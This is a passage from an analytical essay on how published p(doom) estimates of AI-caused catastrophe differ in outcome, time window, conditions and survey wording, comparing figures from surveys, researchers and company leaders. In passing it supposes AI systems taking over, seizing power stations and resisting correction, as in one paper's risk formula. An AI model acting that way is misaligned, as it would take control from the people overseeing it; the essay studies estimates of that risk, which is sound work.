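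One of the critics, who works on preventing AI takeover, said he actually uses probabilities of a bad outcome given how hard it turns out to be to align AI and which strategy people follow. This combines the policy in Yudkowsky's question with the number in p(doom). It also separates how dangerous the technology is from what people do about it, which avoids the fire-engine mistake. But three levels of difficulty and five strategies already require 15 estimates, which is too many for most interviews.

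### Choosing the estimate to fit the decision

The unconditional estimate is the right one for people who have to live with the outcome but can't noticeably affect it. A couple deciding how much to save for retirement should account for everything governments are likely to do, including foolish things. A business-as-usual figure would be too high for them, for the reason Ord gave.

Governments and others who choose the response need estimates of how each option would change the risk. Funders and people choosing careers usually control a much smaller part of the response, so they need to know how much a little more effort would reduce the risk. On Shah's original numbers, much more work by longtermists would reduce the risk from AI from 5% to 4% or 3.3%. If the same work could reduce the risk from a pandemic from 1% to 0.1%, it wouldn't be obvious where the work would do more good, even though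 the risk from AI would be five times as large. At the pessimistic end of Shah's range, the reductions would be nearly the same, at 1 percentage point for AI and 0.9 for a pandemic.

There is a case for using the business-as-usual estimate in a public warning. Ord himself suggested that one in three should perhaps be the headline figure, because it is roughly the amount of risk humanity could eliminate if it responded well. But people may repeat the number without its condition. Aird later listed this as a possible harm of his own database, which draws more attention to the numbers than to the statements around them. Even the introduction to Ord's interview gives his one in six as the chance that recklessness will extinguish humanity's future this century, without mentioning that he had allowed for efforts to reduce the risk. If he had led with one in three, readers would probably have dropped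 "if we carry on as we are" too.

Comparing estimates from different people is harder, because most of them publish only one number. A person's business-as-usual estimate should normally be higher than their unconditional estimate, but no standard factor converts one to the other. Ord's factor is 2. If business as usual means the weak response, the factor is 1 for Farid, 1.9 for Grace, about 3.6 for Lena and about 1.2 for Tomas. Lena's and Tomas's factors differ even though they agree about the risk under each response.

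## How the wording of the question and the kind of answer change the number

A person's estimate can depend on how the question is asked, even if the outcome, causes, date and assumed response stay the same. A survey of the public that accompanied the XPT found a very large effect of this kind.

### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates the XPT's questions about extinction. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' medians (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%).

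The institute then went back to people from the same sample. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in X so that humanity had a "1-in-X" chance of going extinct by 2100. The median answer was now 1 in 15 million, and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the estimate for extinction from all causes had fallen by a factor of 750,000. (Some summaries give 1 in 30 million for all causes, but that is the figure for AI alone.)

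The follow-up changed several things at once. People gave odds instead of percentages and saw examples of rare events. Being asked again may also have suggested to them that their first answer was wrong. To separate these effects, researchers could ask some people for percentages after showing them rare events, and others for odds after showing them only common ones, such as a die landing on five.

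The answer format itself probably affects the estimate. To express 1 in 15 million as a percentage, a respondent has to type 0.0000067, which few people would think of doing. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance. That finding is about people reading a risk rather than estimating one, but if odds sound more alarming, someone who wants to express mild concern may choose a smaller probability when answering in odds.

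The example probabilities shown to respondents can also affect their answers. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a further survey that left out the rarest examples. Several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have been very bad at judging small probabilities, or wanted to say "as unlikely as anything you can show me".

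People who answer in percentages can have a similar problem. Karger recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction. When the interviewer asked whether she meant there was no chance, she said it wasn't zero, but maybe 15%. She apparently meant that the risk was low, as a 15% chance of rain would be, but 15% is higher than most estimates of extinction risk in the XPT.

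Examples can also make an answer more accurate. Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the real figure of about 1 in 50,000. The example helped because she had some idea of how likely death from a sting is compared with death from lightning. People know much less about how the likelihood of extinction compares, so the same example may only give them a number to copy.

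The public's lower answer, 1 in 15 million, isn't obviously better than its 5%. The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone was 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, which is about 650 times higher than the public's figure for all causes. Anyone who accepts the public's figure must think that asteroids, supervolcanoes, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI together pose far less risk than superforecasters assign to natural causes alone. But trusting the 5% would be just as odd, because the same group gave a much lower answer when the question changed.

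When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect could be much smaller than 750,000-fold and still be large. If asking for odds divided the AI experts' 3% estimate by only 1,000, the result would be about 1 in 33,000.

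Surveys that ask for percentages also give different results. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes an earlier survey in which Americans estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, and the median was about 15%, compared with 2% among the XPT's graduates. In another survey, the organisation asked people to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list. Nuclear war was picked by 42% and AI by 4%, whereas the XPT's graduates gave both causes a median of 2% by 2100. These results may be compatible, because a person who thinks nuclear war is slightly more dangerous can pick it from a list and still write 2% for both.

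### A narrower question with a higher answer

According to its *FAQ*, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2022 it asked one random group for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It asked another group the same question but gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median answer was 5% among the 149 people who answered the general question and 10% among the 162 who answered the question about control.

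This is the wrong way round, because the question about control is narrower and its answer can't be higher. If humans fail to control advanced AI and it destroys them, AI advances have caused the catastrophe. But AI advances could also cause one in other ways, for example if a government used AI to design a weapon.

Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and with about 150 people in each group the gap could have been chance. But the medians differed in the same way in 2023, when many more people took part. The figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* are:

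| Cause in the 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

DailyAI reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the question.

This is better evidence than the comparison of nuclear thresholds, which used two groups that researchers had recruited separately. AI Impacts assigned its questions at random, so the groups should have had similar views on average, and the wording is the most likely reason for the gap. Perhaps "inability to control" brings a specific scenario to mind, while "AI advances" leaves respondents to think of one. Some people may also have assumed the inability and estimated the probability of the outcome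 *if* humans couldn't control AI, which could reasonably be higher.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the median answer to the general question was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, the mean of 1,489 answers was 18.2%, and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about one in ten people replied. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

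Wording also has a large effect on forecasts of when AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys. In the fourth survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so one would expect the dates to be much closer. The survey team doesn't know why they are 56 years apart. For a step risk, the choice of question could decide whether most of the estimated danger falls before or after 2070.

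### Listing the ways it could happen

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In one of their studies, Stanford students estimated the probability that a random death in the United States had a particular cause. On average, they gave natural causes 58%, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

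In the theory, each description has some *support*, $s$, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

If A can happen in two ways, $A_1$ and $A_2$, that exclude each other, then naming them can increase the support but not reduce it:

$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

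Suppose a respondent's support is 1 for "extinction" and 19 for "survival", so they estimate the probability of extinction at 1/20, or 5%. A questioner then asks about extinction through AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war or anything else, and the respondent's supports for these are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. The total support for extinction is now 3, and the estimate rises to 3/22, or about 14%. If the questioner had instead listed ways for humanity to survive, the estimate would have fallen.

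A list can improve an estimate by reminding people of something they had overlooked. Listing natural causes of death raised the students' total for natural deaths from 58% to 73%, closer to the true figure of about 92%. But listing accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes raised their total for unnatural deaths from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure of about 8%.

A survey that first describes Aird's five dangers from AI should therefore tend to get higher answers than one that uses only the word "AI". Under the theory, a single named route can also have more support than the general description that includes it, and the answers about controlling AI seem to fit this pattern.

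Dividing an event into successive stages, by contrast, tends to lower the estimate. If someone gives each of Carlsmith's six premises 95%, the product is about 74%. If they give each one 80%, it is about 26%. A person who avoids numbers near 100% can therefore end up with a low total even if no stage seems unlikely to them.

Some surveys require people's answers to add up to 100%. The Stanford students' estimates for all six causes added up to 126%. Dividing each estimate by 1.26 would bring the total to 100%, with 58% for natural causes and 42% for unnatural ones, but the figure for unnatural causes would still be about five times too high.

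The number of options matters as well. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people who divide 100% among several options tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little. Suppose someone believes that extinction has a 2% chance, but their answer is three quarters this belief and one quarter an equal share. With two options, extinction and survival, they would answer

$$0.75 \times 2\% + 0.25 \times 50\% = 14\%$$

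With ten options, an equal share is 10%, and they would answer 4%.

In 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The worst outcome, "extremely bad", gave human extinction as an example. Its median was 5%, the same as for the open question about AI advances. The requirement to total 100% had no visible effect on the median, but the assumption that such machines will exist should raise the answer and might have cancelled out a reduction.

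### Why the Harvard audience said 50%

The Harvard study mentioned earlier differed from AI Impacts' 2023 survey in its sample, wording, answer format and date. Its audience had come in March 2026 to hear Nate Soares of MIRI discuss his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of them worked outside academia. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, 89 of about 180 people answered both before and after the event. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in AI Impacts' survey.

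The audience chose from seven bands, and the organisers calculated the mean by counting each answer as the midpoint of its band. No band is wider than 20 percentage points, so this moved each answer by at most 10 points. If people chose the bands that matched their beliefs, the true mean was at least 40.5%, still far above 16.2%.

The organisers also labelled each band in words, which may have had a larger effect. They called the 20–40% band "possible but unlikely". Someone who thought the catastrophe was possible but unlikely might have chosen that band, and been counted as 30%, even if they would have typed 5% in an empty box. As with Khan's 15%, the label and the number might not mean the same thing to everyone.

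The date probably explains only a little of the gap. Researchers' mean answer to the original question rose by about two points between the 2023 survey and December 2024. It may have risen further in the 15 months before the Harvard event, but it would have had to rise very quickly to get near 50%. The assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" could matter more. Ord's estimate of total risk doubles when he assumes business as usual. Doubling the researchers' 16.2% would account for nearly half the gap, though there is no reason to think their answers would double.

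The remaining factor is the choice of people, which may well be the biggest. But even the same people answered differently after the event, which lasted about an hour, and their mean rose to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Some people may have found the arguments convincing, and others may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The bands also make small changes look large, since a move from 39% to 41% would count as a move from 30% to 50%.

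A future event could measure the effects of the wording and the answer format separately by randomly giving each audience member one of four versions of the question. Each version would either include or omit "unimpeded" and offer either bands or an empty box for the answer. All four groups would have attended the same event on the same day.

### Your own impression and your final view

People's estimates also depend on whether they allow for being wrong. An *independent impression* is a person's conclusion from the arguments as they understand them. An *all-things-considered view* also takes into account what other informed people think and how often one's own reasoning fails. Hinton, for example, gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% as his all-things-considered view.

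*Are we misreporting p(doom)s?* describes an even larger gap between imagined outcomes and stated probability. Its author cannot imagine a convincing scenario in which AI development continues and things turn out well, so the outcome is bad in 100% of their "mental simulations". They still give a p(doom) of 50%, because there is much they don't know or haven't considered. They worry that listeners will take this figure to mean that half of their imagined futures are good.

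A reader suggested the term *Knightian uncertainty*, which refers to uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. But the writer does express it as a probability, and the usual rule for averaging applies. If $w$ is the chance that their reasoning is right, and $r$ is the risk if it is wrong, then

$$P(\text{doom}) = w \times 100\% + (1 - w) \times r$$

Someone may conclude that doom is certain but give their reasoning only a 50% chance of being right. Their overall estimate is then 50% if they assume there is no risk when the reasoning is wrong. That assumption is strange, since a bad argument for doom doesn't make the world safe. If they put the risk in that case at 20%, the total is 60%. A final estimate therefore needs both the probability that the reasoning is wrong and the risk if it is.

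Allowing for other people's opinions can have an equally large effect. Suppose someone's own impression is 55%, and they think other informed people average about 5%. If they give their own impression a weight of one fifth, their final view is 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5% = 15%. Another person might reach 15% from the arguments alone. The two would give the same answer to a survey, even though the first finds the arguments for catastrophe much more convincing.

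Final views can also hide disagreement. If Amara's impression is 40% and Jonas's is 2%, and each gives the other's opinion equal weight, both will report 21%. Anyone who sees only these answers will think the two reached the same conclusion independently. The final view is the right number for a personal decision, but survey researchers need impressions to find out how far people's reasoning differs, or to combine many opinions without counting some twice.

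*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers 241 models from 33 developers gave to AI Impacts' question. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The researchers warn that these aren't independent judgments and probably echo the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts. Adding the models' answers to a survey of people would largely mean counting the earlier surveys again.

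### Zeros and round numbers

In the XPT, some people gave extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of exactly zero. A person who writes 0% may think the event is impossible, or may have rounded down from one in a million. By Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability that starts at exactly zero. Most people who write 0% would presumably reconsider if AIs began seizing power stations, so they must have meant a probability slightly above zero.

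Field gives LeCun's estimate as effectively zero, but LeCun has declined to name an exact number. He has said that extinction from AI is less likely than extinction from an asteroid strike, which would put it below about one in a million this century. Although this is only an upper limit, it is much more informative than 0%.

Answers of 0% cause problems for some averages. Suppose nine people give 5% and a tenth gives 0%. The ordinary mean is 4.5%, and it barely changes if the tenth person really meant one in a million. But the *geometric mean*, which multiplies the ten numbers and takes the tenth root, is zero. Analysts who want to use it have to replace the zero with a small number. The result is about 1.7% if they choose one in a million and about 0.2% if they choose one in a quadrillion, so the analyst's choice can change the result eightfold.

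Rounding up to 1% can distort small estimates just as badly. A person who thinks a risk is 1 in 10,000 may write 1% because it looks like the smallest respectable answer, which overstates their belief a hundredfold. The error grows if they do this for several risks. Someone who gave 1% to each of the 13 kinds of hazard that Beard and colleagues reviewed, and treated them as independent, would have a total risk of

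$$1 - 0.99^{13} \approx 12\%$$

Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. Survey researchers may therefore count someone who has no idea whether AI will destroy humanity as giving it a 50% chance. A "don't know" option, or a follow-up question about what the 50% means, would help to separate these people from those who have considered the matter and think the chances are even.

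Medians can also jump because people answer in round numbers. If people choose only from answers such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering at least 10% rises from 49% to 51%. This may be why the median answer to AI Impacts' general question doubled between its last two surveys, although the mean rose by only about two percentage points.

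## Putting published estimates side by side

The following procedure combines the corrections for outcome, causes, date, assumptions and wording:

1. Find the person's own words, and the question if they were answering one.
2. Fill in the five parts of the estimate: outcome, causes, time window, conditions, and whether it is an own impression or a final view. Write "missing" for any part the person left out.
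3. Choose one target question.
4. Convert each estimate into an answer to that question, and write down the assumptions this takes. The answer may be a value, a range or only a limit.
5. Set aside the estimates that don't convert.
6. Publish the assumptions next to the results.

For step 4, the inclusion rule gives a ceiling if the person estimated something broader than the target, and a floor if they estimated something narrower. This also holds for medians. An estimate that is broader than the target in one respect and narrower in another sets no limit. For example, if the target is extinction before 2100, Shlegeris's 35% for AI takeover within ten years gives neither a ceiling nor a floor.

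The target here is human extinction caused by AI before 2100. Extinction is easier to define than the rest of Ord's definition, which Jhrosenberg and colleagues were unable to define. This choice affects the result. If the target also included permanent disempowerment, the XPT's figure for extinction would become a lower bound, and the summit's 25% would need adjusting only for the causes it covers.

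### What Hinton, Amodei and Hubinger said

A widely read online table of p(doom) values gives Geoffrey Hinton 10–20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10–25%, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, more than 10%. The three described their estimates in different words, so these similar figures may not answer the same question.

On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton if he thought the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years was above 10%. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought an estimate of 1% would be very foolish, and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. When Derbyshire then repeated his answer without mentioning the ten-year period,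 he said yes.

The ten-year window came from her question. Hinton probably accepted it, because in the same interview he said he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now expected it in perhaps ten or fewer. That remark appears in a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026).

A month later Hinton gave the *Guardian* 10–20% for extinction through AI in the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's number wasn't based on science or research. Hinton replied that he wasn't making a prediction but conveying that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He added that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. A number chosen for that purpose may differ from the one he would bet on, and it can stay the same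 while his view changes. In 2023 he gave about 10% to *catastrophic consequences* for humanity, a broader outcome than extinction.

Amodei's estimate is less specific. Axios quoted him in September 2025 as seeing a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Extinction would certainly count, but so might a permanent dictatorship or a terrible war, and the quotation gives no time frame. A few months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticised "doomerism" and called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. So his p(doom) isn't near 100%, but this doesn't show how much of the 25% is extinction.

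When a published estimate doesn't specify an outcome, readers supply their own. In *P(doom)*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) looked Amodei up in the online table and took 10–25% to be Amodei's probability of "something bad happening". Ronacher had also read Amodei's latest essay, and describes its scenario as persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and other nuisances. Someone who saw both the number and the scenario could easily take the number as the probability of that scenario.

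Hubinger was more specific about the outcome. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) states it in the headline, and his estimate covers the next decade. The only unclear word is "could". He presumably meant the chance that AI *will* kill everyone, though the phrase might also mean the chance that AI becomes able to.

The best-specified estimate in the online table comes from the founder of the website 15.ai. On 9 September 2026 he posted that his p(doom) was below 1%. The next day he posted the same figure for "P(humans are extinct by 2100 due to AI)" and explained that he expects humanity will always find ways to intervene. He thus gave the outcome, the cause, the date and the response he expects, and happened to answer the target question exactly.

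### The converted estimates

The table lists these four people alongside Ord, the AI researchers of 2023, the XPT's AI experts and the people at the 2026 summit. Only Hinton's row includes the fifth part, because in 2024 he distinguished his own impression from his final view.

| Who | Number and outcome | Window | Conditions | AI-caused extinction before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder of 15.ai, 2026 | Under 1%: humans extinct because of AI | By 2100 | Expects humanity to intervene | Under 1% |
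| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 3%: AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | None stated | About 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5%: extinction or similarly severe disempowerment through AI | Next 100 years | None stated | At most 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | 10%: existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next 100 years | Expects substantial efforts | At most 10% |
| Hinton, 2026 | 10%, later 10–20%: AI kills all humans | A decade, later "coming decades" | None stated | At least 10% |
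| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10%: AI "could kill all humans" | Next decade | None stated | Over 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25%: things go "really, really badly" | Missing | Missing | At most 25% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 25%: extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | Before 2100 | None stated | At most 25% |

Several entries in the last column depend on assumptions:

- The XPT's 3% is strictly a ceiling, because a world with 4,000 survivors would count, but few forecasters can have had such a world in mind.
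- Ord's ceiling requires "unaligned AI" to cover every way AI could cause extinction, which Aird found unclear.
- Amodei's ceiling requires his window to run at least to 2100. If he meant the next ten years, his 25% sets no limit on extinction before 2100.
- Hubinger's floor requires "could" to mean "will".
- Hinton's floor treats his number as an estimate, although he says it isn't a prediction.

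Assuming a constant hazard would lower Ord's ceiling to 8.1% and the researchers' to 3.9%. The same assumption would turn Hinton's 10% per decade into about 54% by 2100. That is hard to reconcile with the 10–20% he gave for the coming decades, so he evidently doesn't expect every decade to be equally dangerous. A floor avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what happens after 2036.

Other entries in the online table can't be converted. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are listed at "more than 0%", which rules out only impossibility. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave 50% on the assumption that someone builds superintelligence, so converting his figure would also require his probability that someone does. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 5–50%, "depending on the definition of doom". This tenfold range could come entirely from the different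 definitions, even if he has no doubt about how likely each outcome is.

### How much of the spread remains

Before conversion, the estimates from the XPT experts, the researchers, Ord, Amodei and the summit range from 3% to 25%, more than an eightfold spread. After conversion, all five could be 3%, so differences in the questions could account for the whole spread. But the summit's median for AI-caused extinction could also be 20% and the researchers' 0.1%, a 200-fold difference. We can therefore infer very little from the original spread about how much the five disagree.

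Differences in definition can't explain all the disagreement, because estimates of extinction alone also differ. Hinton's and Hubinger's lower bounds are more than three times the XPT experts' 3% and more than ten times the estimate of 15.ai's founder. Timing might explain part of the gap with the XPT experts, who answered in 2022, before the release of GPT-4.

The gap between Hinton, at 10% or more, and the AI researchers, at 5% or less, is less secure because it depends on which survey is used. AI Impacts' newer survey, from December 2024, had a median of 10% for the same outcome with no time limit. Using it would raise the researchers' ceiling to 10%, and the gap could vanish. Estimates can also differ when their figures match. Ord's 10% is a ceiling and Hinton's 10% is a floor, so they agree on the target only if all of Ord's catastrophes are extinctions before 2100 and Hinton's risk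 ends after a decade.

To get single values instead of ceilings, we have to assume what share of each wider outcome is extinction. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25% if AIs take over, while the reader who doubted that AIs would care about humans implied about 90%. Here is what each share gives if we apply it to all four ceilings, use the constant-hazard figures for the researchers and Ord, and attribute all of the summit's risk to AI:

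| | If 25% is extinction | If 90% is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% | 3.5% |
| Ord | 2% | 7% |
| Amodei | 6% | 23% |
| Summit attendees | 6% | 23% |

The choice of share changes every result by a factor of 3.6, far more than the date correction does. It doesn't change the ratios between rows, because it multiplies them all equally. Only the respondents could tell us whether their shares differ. A survey could add one question asking how much of their stated probability is for extinction.

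### How caveats disappear

Conversion starts from the original wording because people drop caveats when they repeat an estimate, which some writers call *hedge drift*. For example, Bensinger's survey asked about lost value, but Scott Alexander listed its result as a probability of extinction. He also attributed it to the average person working in AI alignment, although fewer than half of the people Bensinger asked had replied. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, includes the survey's mean in its *List of p(doom) values* under the heading "AI Safety Researchers".

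The blogger who noticed Alexander's mistake made a similar one in the same article, reporting the summit's 25% as a figure for extinction alone. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief that attributes some of the disagreement about AI risk to imprecise terminology, first gives one group's 25% as a probability of "existential catastrophes" and later as a probability of extinction by 2100. Careful people make these mistakes, probably because "extinction" is the shortest and most vivid name for a range of outcomes.

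The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports the AI researchers' mean of 14.4% as "extinction risk", though the figure also covers disempowerment. It also gives 50% for Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90% in a world where transformative AI arrives very soon. He was describing which estimates he considered reasonable in that scenario. The online table lists this as a p(doom) of 10–90%, without the condition, and the chapter's 50% looks like the midpoint.

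Comparisons of published estimates sometimes list a step in someone's reasoning as their conclusion. In 2023, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio estimated a probability of around 20% that AI "turns out catastrophic", based partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade. An older copy of the online table listed 50% as his p(doom).

Estimates can also be listed with the wrong date or under the wrong name. The online table dates an estimate of 5–50% by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025. He gave it in May 2011, and an editor last consulted the page in 2025. CBS News attributed Hubinger's "more than 10%" to a researcher who spoke after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned. Two days later 凤凰网 attributed it to Coxon. Coxon may have said something similar, but anyone who listed both men would probably be counting one estimate twice.

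### An unmatched list in a research paper

Economists have used such a list to calibrate a model. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner break the risk into four steps: transformative AI arrives ($p_1$), it takes over ($p_2$), its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start ($p_3$), or they fit at first but go wrong later and the AI resists correction ($p_4$). Their formula simplifies to

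$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \big(p_3 + (1 - p_3) \times p_4\big)$$

No expert had estimated these four probabilities, they write, so they chose values that reproduce p(doom) figures from PauseAI's list. For Hinton they used 70%, 90%, 40% and 60%, which give

$$0.7 \times 0.9 \times (0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6) \approx 48\%$$

close to the 50% they took from the list. PauseAI's note on Hinton says that he recently answered "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity, and had earlier mentioned 10%. So an offhand remark about good outcomes became a p(doom), and then a set of four probabilities. Hinton's 10–20% would have fitted the row they made for Elon Musk, which comes to 15%. In that row the chance that AI is misaligned from the start is 10% instead of 40%. Picking a different quotation from the same man would have put him in a world where aligning AI mostly works.

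The estimates also refer to different outcomes. Growiec and Prettner say that p(doom) typically refers to extinction within this century, but their formula counts extinction or permanent disempowerment. They fit the formula to both the superforecasters' 0.38%, which covers only extinction, and Amodei's 10–25%, which has no defined outcome. PauseAI had warned that the people on its list use different definitions and often give no time horizon.

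This weakens the paper only to a limited extent. Growiec and Prettner say the four probabilities are illustrations and should not be attributed to the people named. Their main result, that even a low risk justifies large spending on safety, doesn't depend on who gave which estimate. They also report a figure much closer to the target question. In March 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 5% probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 percentage points from AI. Their estimate was for a stated outcome and date, though they had little to lose by predicting survival.

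### Is an undefined number worth stating?

King proposes dropping the term p(doom) because it is ambiguous and, he thinks, has become a badge for people worried about AI and an easy target for everyone else. He advises naming the exact event when talking to people who understand probability, and telling others in ordinary language that AI is risky. A commenter objected that "it's risky" invites the reply that all technologies are risky and we are still alive, which is hard to answer without returning to probabilities.

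Liron Shapira asks every guest on his programme *Doom Debates* for their p(doom). He accepts much of the criticism of the question, and says the number would be pointless if everyone's were between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests fall outside that range or dispute whether such a probability makes sense. He thinks the question yields only about one bit of information, as much as a coin toss, but that this bit is important. His estimate of the amount is about right, since if a third of guests are outside the range, learning whether a particular guest is gives about 0.92 bits. His example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, at over 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, at under 0.1%. Shapira found their policy disagreement much easier to follow once they had given these numbers.

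Another defender argued that 50% is alarming whatever "doom" means, and no vaguer than "I'm worried about AI risk". The critic he was answering, who didn't object to vagueness as such, replied that people who hear "I'm worried" know they haven't learned much, whereas they treat "40%" as a clear statement and don't notice that they have misunderstood it. A third participant defended asking for a probability because it gets people to say what they otherwise keep to themselves. An AI researcher who is asked about the risk will say it is "high", and a climate scientist will say the same about climate change, but the AI researcher may mean that everyone will probably die.

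Even Shapira's one bit can be wrong. The same critic has met people who think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but would keep a few thousand people alive for science, and who therefore put their p(doom) at about zero. Shapira can catch this by asking his guest what "doom" covers, but someone reading a table can't. His defence therefore works for conversations, while King's advice is better for lists, surveys and headlines. A vague number is also more useful when it is extreme. Many differences in definition could explain the gap between 5% and 25%, but few could explain the gap between Tegmark's estimate and Ball's.

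Lohn thinks these estimates have a more basic problem than differing definitions of doom. He imagines a six-sided die with three sides visible, one marked with a star and two blank. Judging by the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But we can be only 1/6 confident that a star *will* come up, because we know of just one, while it is 4/6 plausible that one *could*, because the three hidden sides might all have stars. Similarly, an expert who says 25% might have strong evidence both for and against catastrophe, or almost no evidence, with one part for catastrophe and three against. Derbyshire's question to Hinton mixed two of these ideas by asking for the *chance* that AI *could* kill everyone.

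Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would help to separate people who have studied the matter and think it finely balanced from people who have no idea. But they don't replace the five parts of an estimate. If someone hasn't said what "doom" covers, these two answers would be as undefined as the original probability.

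## What a median over many estimates shows and hides

Most people who come across dozens of estimates look for a middle figure, usually the median, which has half the answers below it and half above. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the best-known median for human extinction, from an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100 that participants filled in at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median answer for extinction from all causes was 19%. For single causes, the medians included 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons built with molecular nanotechnology, 4% for all wars, 2% for the largest engineered pandemic and 0.05% for the largest natural one.

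Sandberg and Bostrom don't state how many people answered their survey, but Aird found a figure of 13 in the appendix to Beard and colleagues' review. He thinks most readers of his post had already seen the survey's numbers, and that the numbers played a part in his change of career. He also quotes the biosecurity researchers Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who called the estimates "likely highly subjective and unreliable".

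Beard and colleagues assessed ten methods, including opinion surveys, which they rated medium for rigour and low for handling uncertainty. Of the sources they reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source on AI. Seth Baum, another risk researcher, replied that methods that are easier to use tend to give poorer results, and that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability.

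Aird combined the estimates from this review with others in his database. He warns on the database's front sheet that most entries within a category don't estimate exactly the same thing, since they differ in their dates and in whether they cover extinction or existential catastrophe. He adds that the entries are unlikely to be very independent.

### An average of eight different questions

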